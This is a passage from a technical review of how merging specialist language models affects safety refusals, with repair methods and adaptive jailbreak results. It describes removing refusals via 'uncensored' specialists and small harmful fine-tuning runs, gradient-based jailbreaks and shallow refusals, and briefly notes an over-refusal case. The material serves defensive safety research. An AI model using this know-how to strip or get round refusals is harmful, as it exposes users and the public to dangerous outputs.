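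According to Cohere, this final training did more than any other step to make the model respond safely and helpfully. The finished model gave safe answers to 70.4% of Cohere's risky prompts, averaged over five categories, and refused only 1.1% of the harmless requests in XSTest. Command A is therefore good evidence that a process that includes merging can produce a capable model with little over-refusal, but much weaker evidence that a safety specialist's behaviour survives a merge without further training.

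### Whether scale or method explains the differences

Model size can't explain the differences in the Llama-3-8B experiment or in Tung and colleagues' results for one 8-billion-weight model, where coding scores ranged from 27.9 to 59.1 with the same specialists. The merging method doesn't fully explain that range either. Task arithmetic with five specialists and a coefficient of 0.2 is identical to plain averaging, so the gap between task arithmetic's 27.9 and the average's 58.1 must come from the coefficient.

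The rankings also differed between studies. He et al. merged the same Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct specialists and chose the coefficient on separate validation tasks. Task arithmetic then kept an average of 90.0% of specialist performance, slightly more than the 88.6% kept by plain averaging. Fisher merging came last of nine methods in their experiment, at 85.4%, but in Tung et al.'s experiment it came first of seven before repair. The studies used somewhat different tests, but differences in settings and implementation seem at least as important as the choice of method.

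He and colleagues concluded that merging works better on larger models and on models that have already had instruction training. Averaging their results over all nine methods gives the following picture:

| Starting model | Specialist performance kept, plain pretrained version | Specialist performance kept, instruction-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 2 billion weights | 70.8% | 89.2% |
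| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 69.2% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 83.6% | 90.9% |
| Gemma-2, 9 billion | 90.2% | 99.3% |

Larger models kept more among the plain pretrained models, but size had no consistent effect among the instruction-trained ones, where the smaller Llama kept more than the larger one under every method. Instruction training helped at every size. The starting model made a much larger difference than the method. Averaged over all eight starting models, the methods ranged only from 83.0% to 89.7%.

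Part of the benefit of instruction training may be an artefact of how merges are scored. An instruction-trained model can already write code and refuse many harmful requests, so a merge that barely changes it can still score close to the specialists. A high percentage therefore doesn't prove that the specialists' new skills survived, though this hardly matters to a developer who only wants a model that does both jobs.

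The comparison by size is also uneven. He and colleagues trained the specialists with 8 and 9 billion weights at five times the learning rate of the smaller ones, and added reinforcement learning to the larger models' mathematics training. High learning rates tend to make specialists harder to merge, so the higher rate could have hidden an advantage of size in the Llama models.

Command A is more than eight times as large as any other model in these experiments, and its losses on common coding tasks were small. But Cohere also started every specialist from the same instruction-trained model, mixed in data from other fields, tuned the merge weights by hand and trained the model again after merging. Any of these steps could explain the small losses, and a developer can use all of them with an 8-billion-parameter model. The experiments with small models used Llama and Gemma versions from 2024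 or earlier, so their exact percentages may not apply to newer models, even of the same size.

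## Ways to protect refusals during a merge

After merging left faults in Command A, Cohere repaired them with further training. Many developers lack the safety data or computing budget to do the same, so researchers have looked for ways to keep or restore refusals mostly through arithmetic on existing weights. The simplest methods adjust every weight that fine-tuning changed, while more selective ones adjust only some layers. All of them use an aligned model with the same architecture as the specialist, so they can't add refusals that no available model has.

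### Moving back towards the aligned original

When a developer has fine-tuned an aligned model for code, the aligned original is the starting model and its weights are already at hand. Farn and colleagues interpolate between the two:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{aligned}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{code}} = \theta_{\text{aligned}} + \lambda\,\tau_{\text{code}}$$

The method multiplies the coding change by λ, a number between 0 and 1, and adds no refusal vector, as the right-hand side shows. With a LoRA adapter, that means multiplying the adapter by λ. This scaling shrinks both the new skill and the damage to refusals, so the method can help only if refusals recover faster than coding skill fades as λ falls.

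Farn and colleagues fine-tuned three aligned models on 10,000 programming examples, using three random seeds for each model. They measured coding skill by pass@10, the share of HumanEval problems a model solves in at least one of ten attempts, which is more lenient than pass@1. They measured safety with two lists of plain harmful requests, AdvBench (520 requests) and HEx-PHI (330 requests, compiled by Qi and colleagues).

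| Model | Version | pass@10 | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Aligned original | 71.63% | 0.00% | 1.22% |
| Llama-3-8B | Fine-tuned for code | 74.19% | 2.25% | 11.67% |
| Llama-3-8B | Merged | 75.32% | 0.71% | 4.27% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Aligned original | 51.96% | 0.58% | 0.00% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Fine-tuned for code | 52.63% | 2.76% | 5.76% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Merged | 53.04% | 1.73% | 3.03% |
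| Qwen2.5-7B | Aligned original | 85.89% | 0.38% | 9.09% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned for code | 88.06% | 0.64% | 7.98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Merged | 89.37% | 0.32% | 7.88% |

The merge undid about 70% of the safety loss in Llama and about half of it in Gemma, and all three merged models coded slightly better than the specialists. Qwen had lost almost nothing, so there was little to restore. This was a fairly mild test. Seth and colleagues saw code training cut one Llama model's refusal rate by 64.5 percentage points, and these results don't show that interpolation would repair damage on that scale.

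In a harder case, Llama answered 38.85% of the HEx-PHI requests harmfully after medical training. Linear interpolation reduced this to 4.06%, but SLERP reduced it only to 24.26%. The two methods do nearly the same calculation when the models are closely related, so the gap probably comes from λ. Farn and colleagues chose λ separately for each method by its score on medical validation examples, without considering safety. The two merged models scored only 0.005 apart on the medical test. A developer who chooses λ on skill alone could easily miss a much safer model that is about as good at the task.

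### Adding a safety vector

Interpolation weakens the coding change everywhere. RESTA, a method that Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, introduced, keeps the coding change at full strength and adds a second vector to offset the damage. They assume that the task vector is the sum of a useful part and a step away from safety:

$$\tau_{\text{code}} = \tau_{\text{skill}} - \kappa\,\delta_{\text{safe}}$$

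Here $\delta_{\text{safe}}$ is the change that safety training makes, and κ is the unknown amount of it that fine-tuning has undone. Adding $\gamma\,\delta_{\text{safe}}$ to the specialist leaves

$$\theta_{\text{aligned}} + \tau_{\text{skill}} - (\kappa-\gamma)\,\delta_{\text{safe}}$$

If γ equals κ, the damage cancels. If γ is smaller than κ, some damage remains. If γ is larger, the model exceeds its original level of safety and may start refusing harmless requests.

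Subtracting a pretrained model from its aligned version gives a $\delta_{\text{safe}}$ that also contains everything the model learned about being helpful. To isolate refusals, Bhardwaj and colleagues instead fine-tune the aligned model on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers, then subtract the result from the aligned original. Such a short training run leaves general skills mostly unchanged, so the difference should consist largely of refusals. However, the developer has to build a harmful model and keep it secure.

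The tests used Llama-2-7B-Chat with γ = 0.5. The 100 questions for the safety vector came from CatQA, the first safety test below. HarmfulQA covers other topics, so it is the fairer test.

| Version | Harmful answers, CatQA | Harmful answers, HarmfulQA | HumanEval problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned original | 2.18% | 1.53% | 11.59% |
| Fine-tuned for code with LoRA | 46.39% | 29.74% | 15.85% |
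| The same, plus safety vector | 20.93% | 8.67% | 14.63% |
| Fine-tuned for code, all weights | 26.98% | 13.40% | 18.29% |
| The same, plus safety vector | 3.85% | 1.54% | 17.68% |

Adding the safety vector restored nearly all the safety of the fully fine-tuned model, which then solved one fewer of the 164 HumanEval problems. The LoRA model still gave harmful answers to a fifth of the CatQA questions and solved two fewer HumanEval problems, which matters because LoRA training had gained it only seven. Thinning out the coding vector with DARE before adding the safety vector made little difference for either model.

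*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) offers one possible reason why safety vectors reduce skill so little. It compared the main directions of safety updates with those of the model's own weights. The similarity was typically below 0.1 for safety training with LoRA and generally above 0.4 when all weights were trained. An update that is nearly perpendicular to the directions the model uses most should disturb ordinary work less. Bhardwaj and colleagues' coding results neither support nor contradict this, because they depend on just one or two problems.

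### Adding the whole alignment vector

Some specialists come from a pretrained model and never learned to refuse in the first place. Moving such a specialist back towards its starting model would not help. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, use the aligned version of the same pretrained model as a donor. Their method, MergeAlign, is task arithmetic with both coefficients set to 1:

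$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{pretrained}} + \tau_{\text{domain}} + \tau_{\text{aligned}}$$

It needs three sets of weights and no data, and the merge takes three to four minutes on one graphics processor. Thakkar and colleagues applied it to medical and financial specialists derived from Llama-3-8B, with Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the aligned model. The safety column gives the share of safe answers to 659 requests that people had written to provoke harmful replies:

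| Model | Medical accuracy | Safe answers | Financial accuracy | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain specialist | 61.37% | 29.74% | 74.47% | 52.95% |
| Aligned model | 58.07% | 98.78% | 70.84% | 98.78% |
| SLERP | 62.20% | 92.26% | 73.24% | 92.41% |
| MergeAlign | 61.33% | 98.33% | 74.07% | 97.87% |

On average, the merged models kept nearly all of both source models' strengths, but results varied between tests. Accuracy fell from 74.42% to 67.58% on a test of answering questions about company financial reports in conversation, and rose from 65.56% to 74.32% on a test of judging the sentiment of financial phrases.

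Thakkar and colleagues also tried preference training on the medical specialist, using up to three passes over 7,000 examples. On BeaverTails, a second safety test, the best version gave 89.55% safe answers, against 99.67% for the merge, and it also scored lower on medicine. This doesn't show that merging beats training in general, because the merge benefited from Meta's own alignment work, which was far larger than a small team could repeat.

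Coefficients below 1 made the merged models worse. Thakkar and colleagues noticed that their merges lay about equally far from both source models and thought this might explain the good trade-off. But the distance from the merge to the specialist is the length of the alignment vector, and the distance to the aligned model is the length of the domain vector, so equal distances only mean that the two vectors were about equally long. Similar lengths may still matter, because Yoshida and colleagues found that task arithmetic works less well when one vector is much longer than the other.

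Thakkar and colleagues merged Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B with the aligned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which improved safety and hardly changed the MBPP coding score. When they did the same with Qwen-2.5-Math-7B, the merge lost both safety and mathematical skill. They suspect that mathematics relies on reasoning abilities that small weight changes easily disrupt. But the difference could also arise if the mathematics model had moved further from the pretrained model than the code model had. Randomly dropping half of the changes with DARE recovered some of both skill and safety. Ma and colleagues found a similar contrast between code and mathematics in their merges.

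Thakkar and colleagues' examples also include a likely case of over-refusal. When asked how to make a walkway slippery, the medical specialist model explained how, while the merged model warned that doing so was dangerous. They count this as an improvement, but the warning could equally be an unhelpful answer to somebody building a film set.

### Choosing coefficients with safety data

MergeAlign works with fixed coefficients, but many developers search for the coefficients that give the best skill. In 2024, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, found that such a search can spread one model's unsafe behaviour to the merge. They treated an aligned general model as the base and added a specialist's difference from it. The arithmetic explains much of the problem. Suppose the aligned model is the pretrained model plus a change a, and the specialist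 is the same pretrained model plus a change d. The difference between them is d − a, so the merge is

$$\theta_{\text{aligned}} + \lambda(d-a) = \theta_{\text{pretrained}} + (1-\lambda)\,a + \lambda\,d$$

Every increase in the specialist model's share of the merge removes some of the change made by alignment training. A search that scores only specialist knowledge doesn't penalise this loss, so it can keep raising the specialist's share.

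Hammoud and colleagues' remedy is to include refusals in the search. A model without safety training writes harmful questions, and all the models in the merge answer them. A classifier then picks out the refusals, and the researchers keep one per question. They also have each specialist write questions and answers about its own subject. They use about 1,000 examples of each kind and look for the coefficients that minimise

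$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{expert}}$$

where each loss is low when the merged model finds the desired answers probable. An evolutionary algorithm runs the search. It builds a batch of merges with random coefficients, scores them, and draws the next batch from coefficients near the best ones.

These are the results with TIES for two pairs of models. One pair joined an aligned Mistral model with a science and mathematics specialist, and the other joined Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a biology specialist:

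| Model | Safe answers, Mistral pair | Science accuracy | Safe answers, Llama pair | Biology accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 91.5% | 49.6% | 97.9% | 68.9% |
| Specialist | 64.8% | 53.1% | 48.3% | 71.8% |
| Merge, manual search | 72.7% | 53.7% | 89.3% | 74.1% |
| Merge, subject data only | 61.6% | 52.0% | 79.8% | 73.2% |
| Merge, subject and safety data | 78.1% | 54.2% | 96.0% | 73.6% |

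When the automatic search used only subject data, the Mistral merge was less safe than either source model. Adding safety data raised its share of safe answers by 16.5 points and also improved its accuracy. Hammoud and colleagues set α, which controls the balance between the two losses, to 0.3. Raising it to 1 lowered the Llama merge's share of safe answers from 96.0% to 88.9% without improving accuracy.

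The Mistral merge still fell 13 points short of its aligned source. A search over a few coefficients can find the best mixture of two models but can't separate a specialist's knowledge from its unsafe behaviour when both are encoded in the same task vector. None of these specialists was a coding model.

Later work such as *MergeBench* and SigMerge keeps the central idea of treating safety as a skill to measure and optimise like any other. SigMerge no longer relies on a single coefficient per model.

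### Resetting selected layers

If fine-tuning has harmed refusals in only a few layers, there is no need to disturb the others. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, look for the harmful layers by comparing a LoRA update with the change that alignment training made to the same weight matrix:

$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{pretrained}}$$

From this they build a matrix that is meant to project the update onto the directions of alignment. They give an exact formula and a faster one:

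$$\hat{C} = V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top} \qquad\qquad C = \frac{VV^{\top}}{\lVert V\rVert_F}$$

The denominator on the right is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. For each adapted matrix, the method computes the cosine between the fine-tuning update ΔW and its projected version CΔW. If the cosine falls below a threshold, the method replaces ΔW with CΔW; otherwise it keeps ΔW. This requires the pretrained and aligned weights but no data or training.

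Hsu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise dialogues, with 100 harmful examples mixed into 1,000 ordinary ones. Afterwards, the model answered 45.45% of harmful requests without any refusal phrase. Projecting seven of the adapted matrices, about 11% of the total, cut this to 8.79%. The summary score, which measures word overlap with a reference, fell from 50.66% to 49.79%, far above the original model's 34%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed about 35% of its matrices projected, and its share of unrefused requests only halved, from 20.61% to 10.30%. Hsu and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows the method could design fine-tuning data to get around it.

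### Replacing selected layers

SafeMERGE, which Djuhera and colleagues built on Safe LoRA, uses the same cosine test but a different repair. It blends each suspect update with the matching update from a safety specialist:

$$\Delta W_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\Delta W_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$$

The safety specialist is a second LoRA adapter, trained from the same aligned model.

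Here is one decision with invented numbers, for a matrix with only four weights:

$$V = \begin{pmatrix}0.03 & 0\\ 0 & 0.01\end{pmatrix} \qquad \Delta W_{\text{task}} = \begin{pmatrix}0.01 & 0.01\\ 0.02 & 0.02\end{pmatrix} \qquad \Delta W_{\text{safe}} = \begin{pmatrix}0.03 & 0.02\\ 0 & 0.01\end{pmatrix}$$

Alignment training mainly changed the top row, while the coding update mainly changed the bottom row. Multiplying the update by $VV^{\top}$ scales its two rows in the ratio 9 to 1, so the projected update points in the direction of (9, 9, 2, 2), while the original points in the direction of (1, 1, 2, 2). The cosine between them is

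$$\frac{9+9+4+4}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{170}} \approx 0.63$$

With a threshold of 0.7, the matrix fails the test. At α = 0.8, SafeMERGE replaces the update with

$$0.8\,\Delta W_{\text{task}} + 0.2\,\Delta W_{\text{safe}} = \begin{pmatrix}0.014 & 0.012\\ 0.016 & 0.018\end{pmatrix}$$

The merge keeps most of the coding change but moves the top row towards the safety specialist. If the rows of the coding update had been swapped, with 0.02 in the top row and 0.01 in the bottom row, the cosine would have been 0.92 and SafeMERGE would have left the update unchanged.

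Safe LoRA's fast formula has a more drastic effect on the same matrix. The diagonal entries of C are about 0.028 and 0.003, so the "projected" update is less than 3% of its original size. A true projection would not shrink an update just because V is small. Real weight changes are usually smaller still, so Safe LoRA probably works by resetting the suspect matrices almost to their aligned values. This fits a result from Hsu and colleagues, who fine-tuned Llama-2 on only harmful examples and then projected every adapted matrix. The resulting model and the original both failed to refuse 3.03% of harmful requests, and their helpfulness scores were 6.34 and 6.31 out of 10.

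The exact formula has the opposite problem. When V is square and invertible, as it is here, the formula gives the identity matrix and changes nothing. Hsu and colleagues still got safer models with it, so the matrices in their models were presumably not invertible, or rounding errors played a part. The fast version worked slightly better in their tests, which is less surprising given that it is a different operation.

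Djuhera and colleagues compared several methods on models fine-tuned for school mathematics. DirectHarm is a list of plain harmful requests, and "mixed training" means adding 2,500 safety examples to the mathematics data before fine-tuning:

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B: problems correct | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful answers, DirectHarm | Qwen-2.5-7B: problems correct | Qwen-2.5-7B: harmful answers, DirectHarm |
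|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned original | 73.80% | 11.30% | 54.60% | 14.20% |
| Fine-tuned | 78.24% | 28.30% | 77.00% | 22.10% |
| Mixed training | 77.40% | 12.50% | 77.80% | 12.50% |
| RESTA | 74.20% | 11.90% | 56.30% | 18.30% |
| Safe LoRA | 77.90% | 15.10% | 78.10% | 19.40% |
| SafeMERGE | 78.50% | 8.80% | 78.40% | 10.10% |

SafeMERGE did best in every column. RESTA erased nearly all the mathematical gain, a much larger loss than Bhardwaj and colleagues had found. The original harmful data were not available, so Djuhera and colleagues built their own safety vector from other questions, which may account for some of the difference. They also tested a version of Farn and colleagues' interpolation, but their formula adds half of the aligned model's weights to the full weights of the fine-tuned one. Taken literally, it makes the weights about one and a half times too large, so the poor results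 for this version are weak evidence about ordinary interpolation.

The comparison with Safe LoRA favours SafeMERGE because its safety specialist was trained on additional safety examples, which Safe LoRA never uses. Mixed training had access to the same kind of data, so it is the fairest comparison. SafeMERGE's lead over it on DirectHarm was 3.7 points for Llama and 2.4 for Qwen. That gain is useful but not decisive for a developer who wants to reuse one safety specialist for many tasks.

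The cosine test seems to matter. When Djuhera and colleagues selected layers by how far each had moved, ignoring direction, Llama's accuracy fell to 42.10% and its harmful answers fell only to 17.40%. The best thresholds were between 0.65 and 0.75, with the task update keeping 70% to 80% of the weight. At those settings, SafeMERGE altered 28 or 29 of the 64 adapted matrices in the Llama models and 34 of 56 in the Qwen models. Merging just eight removed much of the harm. Djuhera and colleagues appear to have chosen these settings on the same tests they used to report results, so new tasks may need some retuning.

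The method's tests covered mathematics, medical questions and telecommunications, so its effect on code is still unknown. Code training may damage different layers. A developer can check which ones with little compute, since the test needs only the weights, but should then measure pass@1 as well as refusals.

### A cleaner safety vector for code, mathematics and medicine

Selecting layers is one way to limit side effects. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EnchTable*, try to make the safety vector itself less disruptive. The trouble with an ordinary vector is that its effect depends on whatever else has changed in the model. They therefore train the vector on a linear approximation of the network:

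$$f(x;\theta+\delta) \approx f(x;\theta) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)\cdot\delta$$

A safety vector and a coding vector interfere with each other somewhat when merged, because real networks are only roughly linear over small changes. In a fully linear model, their effects on the output would add up independently. EnchTable deals with this interference during the merge by scaling the safety vector in two stages, one coarse and one fine. The developer needs the pretrained model and an aligned model of the same architecture, but not the specialist's training data.

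Wu and colleagues tested EnchTable on specialists in code, mathematics and medicine. The coding specialist did especially badly on safety, giving unsafe answers to 80.2% of the test requests. They report that EnchTable gave lower unsafe rates and better task scores than earlier methods across these fields. In medicine, it left 0.2% of answers unsafe with a task score of 0.738, while the best earlier method left 4.8% unsafe and scored 0.569. A safety vector made by plain task arithmetic left 23.3% unsafe, which is more evidence that RESTA's success depends on the task.

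Other methods select at an even finer level. LED-Merging chooses individual weights, and LSSF, a 2026 method that Djuhera and colleagues mention, uses matrix decomposition to isolate a small set of safety directions. These methods take more effort than SafeMERGE, which needs only a cosine similarity and a weighted average for each matrix, and so far there is little evidence that the extra effort is justified for a coding model.

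### Interpolating towards the pretrained model

Interpolation can also remove safety. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, moved instruction-tuned models part of the way back to their pretrained versions because instruction training tends to make models overconfident. A halfway merge of Gemma-3-12B answered 44.1% of a hard knowledge test correctly, compared with 39.8% for the instruction-tuned model and 42.4% for the pretrained one. Its average gap between confidence and accuracy was half that of the instruction-tuned model.

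The safety results were much less attractive. ToxiGen measures how well a model avoids hateful text, and higher scores are safer. In the table, λ is the share of the instruction-tuning change that the merge keeps:

| λ | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 86.4 | 82.8 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.3 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.5 |
| 0 (pretrained) | 43.2 | 60.3 |

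With nine-tenths of the change still in place, Gemma had lost about two-thirds of the safety that instruction training had added, and Qwen had lost all of it. Refusals may be more robust than these results suggest, since Ma and colleagues' Model Stock merge of Llama models stayed safe with less than half of the aligned model's vector. Hu and colleagues didn't test refusals, so a developer who wants the gain in calibration has to measure refusals separately.

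Hu and colleagues defend merging a pretrained model with its instruction-tuned version by appealing to a "Safety Floor". Anyone can already download the pretrained model, so they argue that publishing a merge at least as safe as that model exposes the public to no new danger.

Hu and colleagues' own figures don't quite support the second step, the claim that no merge is less safe than the pretrained model. All nine Qwen merges they tested scored below the pretrained Qwen on ToxiGen, by up to 2.5 points. On a test of hazardous knowledge, where lower is safer, the worst merges scored 1.7 points above the pretrained Qwen and 2.6 above the pretrained Gemma. These differences are small and may be noise.

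A more general objection is that a merge no more willing than the pretrained model to help with something dangerous could still be more useful to a malicious person, because it follows instructions better. In one test, the pretrained Gemma followed only 19.4% of the instructions, while the merge at λ = 0.9 followed 76.2%. But such a person has easier options. People already share models that they have built to be unsafe, and fine-tuning on a hundred examples is enough to make an aligned model unsafe. One more merge of two public models therefore probably adds very little danger. This reasoning doesn't cover a company's private weights, because no public model provides a baseline for their risk.

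None of this makes a merge safe enough to deploy. A merged coding assistant replaces the aligned assistant its users had before, so its safety should be compared with that assistant's rather than with a raw pretrained model's. By that standard, the halfway Gemma merge falls from 86.4 to 43.3 on ToxiGen, even though it stays above its floor. Hu and colleagues call for thorough safety testing before anyone uses such a model.

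## Whether a merged model's refusals hold under attack

Almost all the safety scores in the earlier sections come from static tests, which put a fixed list of harmful requests to a model once. An adaptive test changes the prompts in response to the model under test, imitating someone who rewords a refused request and tries again. In *When Skills Meet Safety* (August 2026), Ma, Shi and colleagues, a different team from the one behind LED-Merging, ran both kinds of test on the same merged models. Their benchmark, SkillSafe-Bench, shows that a merged model can refuse most plainly worded harmful requests and still comply under attack, often because the aligned model had the same weakness before the merge.

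### The 120 merges

The team used three aligned models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B). For each, they chose a mathematics specialist and an "uncensored" specialist, a public variant whose maker had removed its refusals. They merged each specialist into its aligned model using four methods (linear interpolation, task arithmetic, TIES, and DARE with TIES) at five merge coefficients from 0.2 to 1, for a total of 120 merges.

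The team tested every merge on the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench. An answer counted as harmful only if both HarmBench's own classifier and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged it. Adaptive tests take about three hours per model, so the team ran them only on selected merges, with 50 requests drawn at random from the 400. The main attack was an automated search that uses the model's gradients.

The merging method made almost no difference to the static scores. For any given model, specialist and coefficient, the four methods' attack success rates were within 3.5 points of each other. Gaps were much larger in earlier comparisons, but those merges combined several task vectors. Here each merge adds one task vector to an aligned model, so TIES has no sign conflicts to resolve, and linear interpolation and task arithmetic do the same calculation. The 120 merges are therefore closer to 30 separate experiments.

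### Similar static scores, different results under attack

These are the attack success rates on the 50 requests, for merges by task arithmetic:

| Model | Qwen, static | Qwen, adaptive | Llama, static | Llama, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 24% | 48% | 20% | 22% |
| With mathematics, λ = 0.2 | 24% | 38% | 8% | 6% |
| With mathematics, λ = 0.6 | 10% | 28% | 6% | 12% |
| With mathematics, λ = 1 | 12% | 36% | 4% | 10% |
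| With uncensored, λ = 0.6 | 52% | 54% | 30% | 34% |

At λ = 0.6, the two mathematics merges look about equally safe on the static test, but under adaptive testing Qwen's attack success rate is more than twice Llama's. Averaged over the first four rows, which include the unmerged models, adaptive testing raised the rate by 20 points for Qwen and 3 for Llama. For the mathematics merges alone, the increases are about 19 and 3 points.

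Ma, Shi and colleagues suspected that merging weakens the deeper part of safety training but leaves the surface intact. The table doesn't support this. The aligned Qwen model complied with 48% of requests before merging, more than any of its mathematics merges did, so the weakness in those merges came from the aligned model.

Mistral was unsafe on both tests from the start, at 50% each. On the full 400 requests, adding the mathematics specialist raised its static rate from 48% to about 65%, so even a harmless skill can weaken refusals in a weakly aligned model. The static test detected both this change and the uncensored specialists. A high static rate is therefore a good reason to reject a merge, though passing the static test is weak evidence that a merge is safe.

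### Other attacks and other models

The team also tried the same six well-known jailbreak wordings on every request. These wordings succeeded on 66% to 76% of requests against Qwen's mathematics merges and 22% to 24% against Llama's. One wording, used alone, succeeded on 74% of requests against a Qwen merge, while four of the others succeeded on 14% or less. A single fixed wording is a static test, so a developer who lacks the resources for adaptive attacks could have found Qwen's weakness with a better list of prompts.

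Giving the gradient-based search five times as many steps left the merges far apart, at 40% for Qwen and 12% for Llama. Attacks by a small language model gave 16% and 8%. On three further models, however, the attacks disagreed:

| Model | Static, aligned | Static, merged | Six wordings, aligned | Six wordings, merged | Gradient search, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8% | 14% | 54% | 70% | 10% |
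| Phi-4-mini | 12% | 14% | 16% | 14% | 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 2% | 64% | 60% | 4% |

Gemma refused almost every plain request but complied with most of the reworded ones. The gradient search ranked the merges in nearly the opposite order, with Phi as the weakest, so a developer who ran only that attack would have picked the wrong model. Qwen2.5-14B is the only case here that suggests merging a harmless skill adds weakness, but its rise from 54% to 70% is only eight requests. An uncensored specialist did far more damage, taking Phi from 16% to 72% on the six wordings, so a robust aligned model doesn't protect a merge from a bad specialist.

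Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, found a similar split in unmerged models. Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and the larger Phi-4 all refused at least 96% of direct requests. When the requests were placed in a hypothetical setting, Qwen complied with 66% and Gemma with 56%, compared with 26% for Llama and 32% for Phi. When the text of the requests was disguised, all four models complied with 56% to 62%. These figures are provisional and may be too high. The judge also counted partly harmful answers, and a non-expert human labeller found much lower rates of harm in a preliminary check.

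Llama's robustness also depends on the attacker's budget and the scoring. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025), an attack of the same gradient-based type broke unmerged Llama-3.1-8B on 71% to 85% of requests in five set-ups and 47% in a sixth. They counted a success if any of many attempts worked. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

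$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If each independent attempt at an attack has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 attempts succeeds is 98%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use this calculation in *Comparison requires valid measurement* to show why attack success rates that count attempts differently can't be compared.

Qwen's weakness may not extend to its successors. Four Qwen3.5 models scored 98 or 99 out of 100 on an adaptive test in *aiXamine* (2026), a broad safety benchmark. Other recent models still score much lower on the adaptive test than on direct jailbreaks (23 versus 97 for Grok 4). Defences can also do well in initial tests and then fail against adaptive attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) attacked twelve defences, most of which were originally reported to have near-zero attack success rates, and achieved success rates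 above 90% against most of them.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

One explanation for the gap is that refusals are shallow, meaning that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful requests, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The plain pretrained model answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers made its answers begin with a refusal phrase, the harmful share fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. A pretrained model can already continue a refusal, so safety training can succeed by supplying only the opening. But once an answer had started harmfully, the aligned models continued it more than half the time.

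Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* why training concentrates on the opening of a refusal. Fine-tuning raises the score of each token in an example refusal in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. This factor would be 0.98 for a first word with a probability of 0.02, but only 0.05 for a later word with a probability of 0.95. The real difference is smaller, since later words had average probabilities of only about 0.5 in their measurements. They also found that a model can turn to harmful content well after it has begun to refuse, so making refusals longer wouldn't fully solve the problem.

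A static test can't show how close a model is to answering a request it refuses. Suppose one model gives a refusal opening a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.55. If both always choose the most probable opening, both refuse the unaltered request and get the same score. But a much smaller change of wording could make the second model answer.

This account plausibly explains why static tests miss weaknesses, but not why Qwen is weaker than Llama, whose refusals may be shallow too. Ma, Shi and colleagues didn't measure the opening tokens of their merged models' responses, and none of their measurements of the models' weights predicted which models' refusals would fail under attack. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that the evidence for shallow refusals holds in selected models and settings, but doesn't show that safety as a whole is a filter added on top.

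### Merging a coding specialist into Qwen

Separately from the 120 merges, the team trained a coding specialist from Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA and merged it back. The merged model's attack success rate was 24% on the static test, compared with 20% for the aligned model, and 50% on the adaptive test, compared with 48%. The merged model therefore stayed close to the aligned model on both tests and shared its weakness under attack.

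This result is encouraging for developers who want to add coding skill, but it comes from one merge of one model. Qwen models also lost almost no safety to code training in experiments by Farn and colleagues and by Seth and colleagues, while some Llama models lost a great deal. The paper on the merge gives no pass@1 score for it, so it doesn't show how much coding skill the merged model kept.

### Screening a specialist before the merge

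Ma, Shi and colleagues propose a way to spot a dangerous specialist from its weights alone. They subtract an uncensored model from the aligned one to get a safety vector. In each layer they find the k main directions of this vector, which form the columns of a matrix U. The overlap of a specialist's task vector τ with these directions is

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\lVert UU^{\top}\tau\rVert^2}{\lVert\tau\rVert^2}$$

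An overlap of 1 means that the task vector lies entirely within the safety directions, and 0 means that it is perpendicular to them. In the four-weight example, if the refusal vector (−0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.5) is the only safety direction, the code vector (0.4, −0.1, 0.3, 0.0) has an overlap of 0.31, which is the squared cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

Real coding and mathematics specialists had overlaps of about 0.001, as did specialists in medicine, finance and law. The uncensored specialists in the main experiment had overlaps of 0.99, partly because the team had used uncensored models made by the same recipe to define the safety directions.

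SubSafe-Merge removes the overlapping part before merging:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{aligned}} + \lambda\,(I - UU^{\top})\,\tau$$

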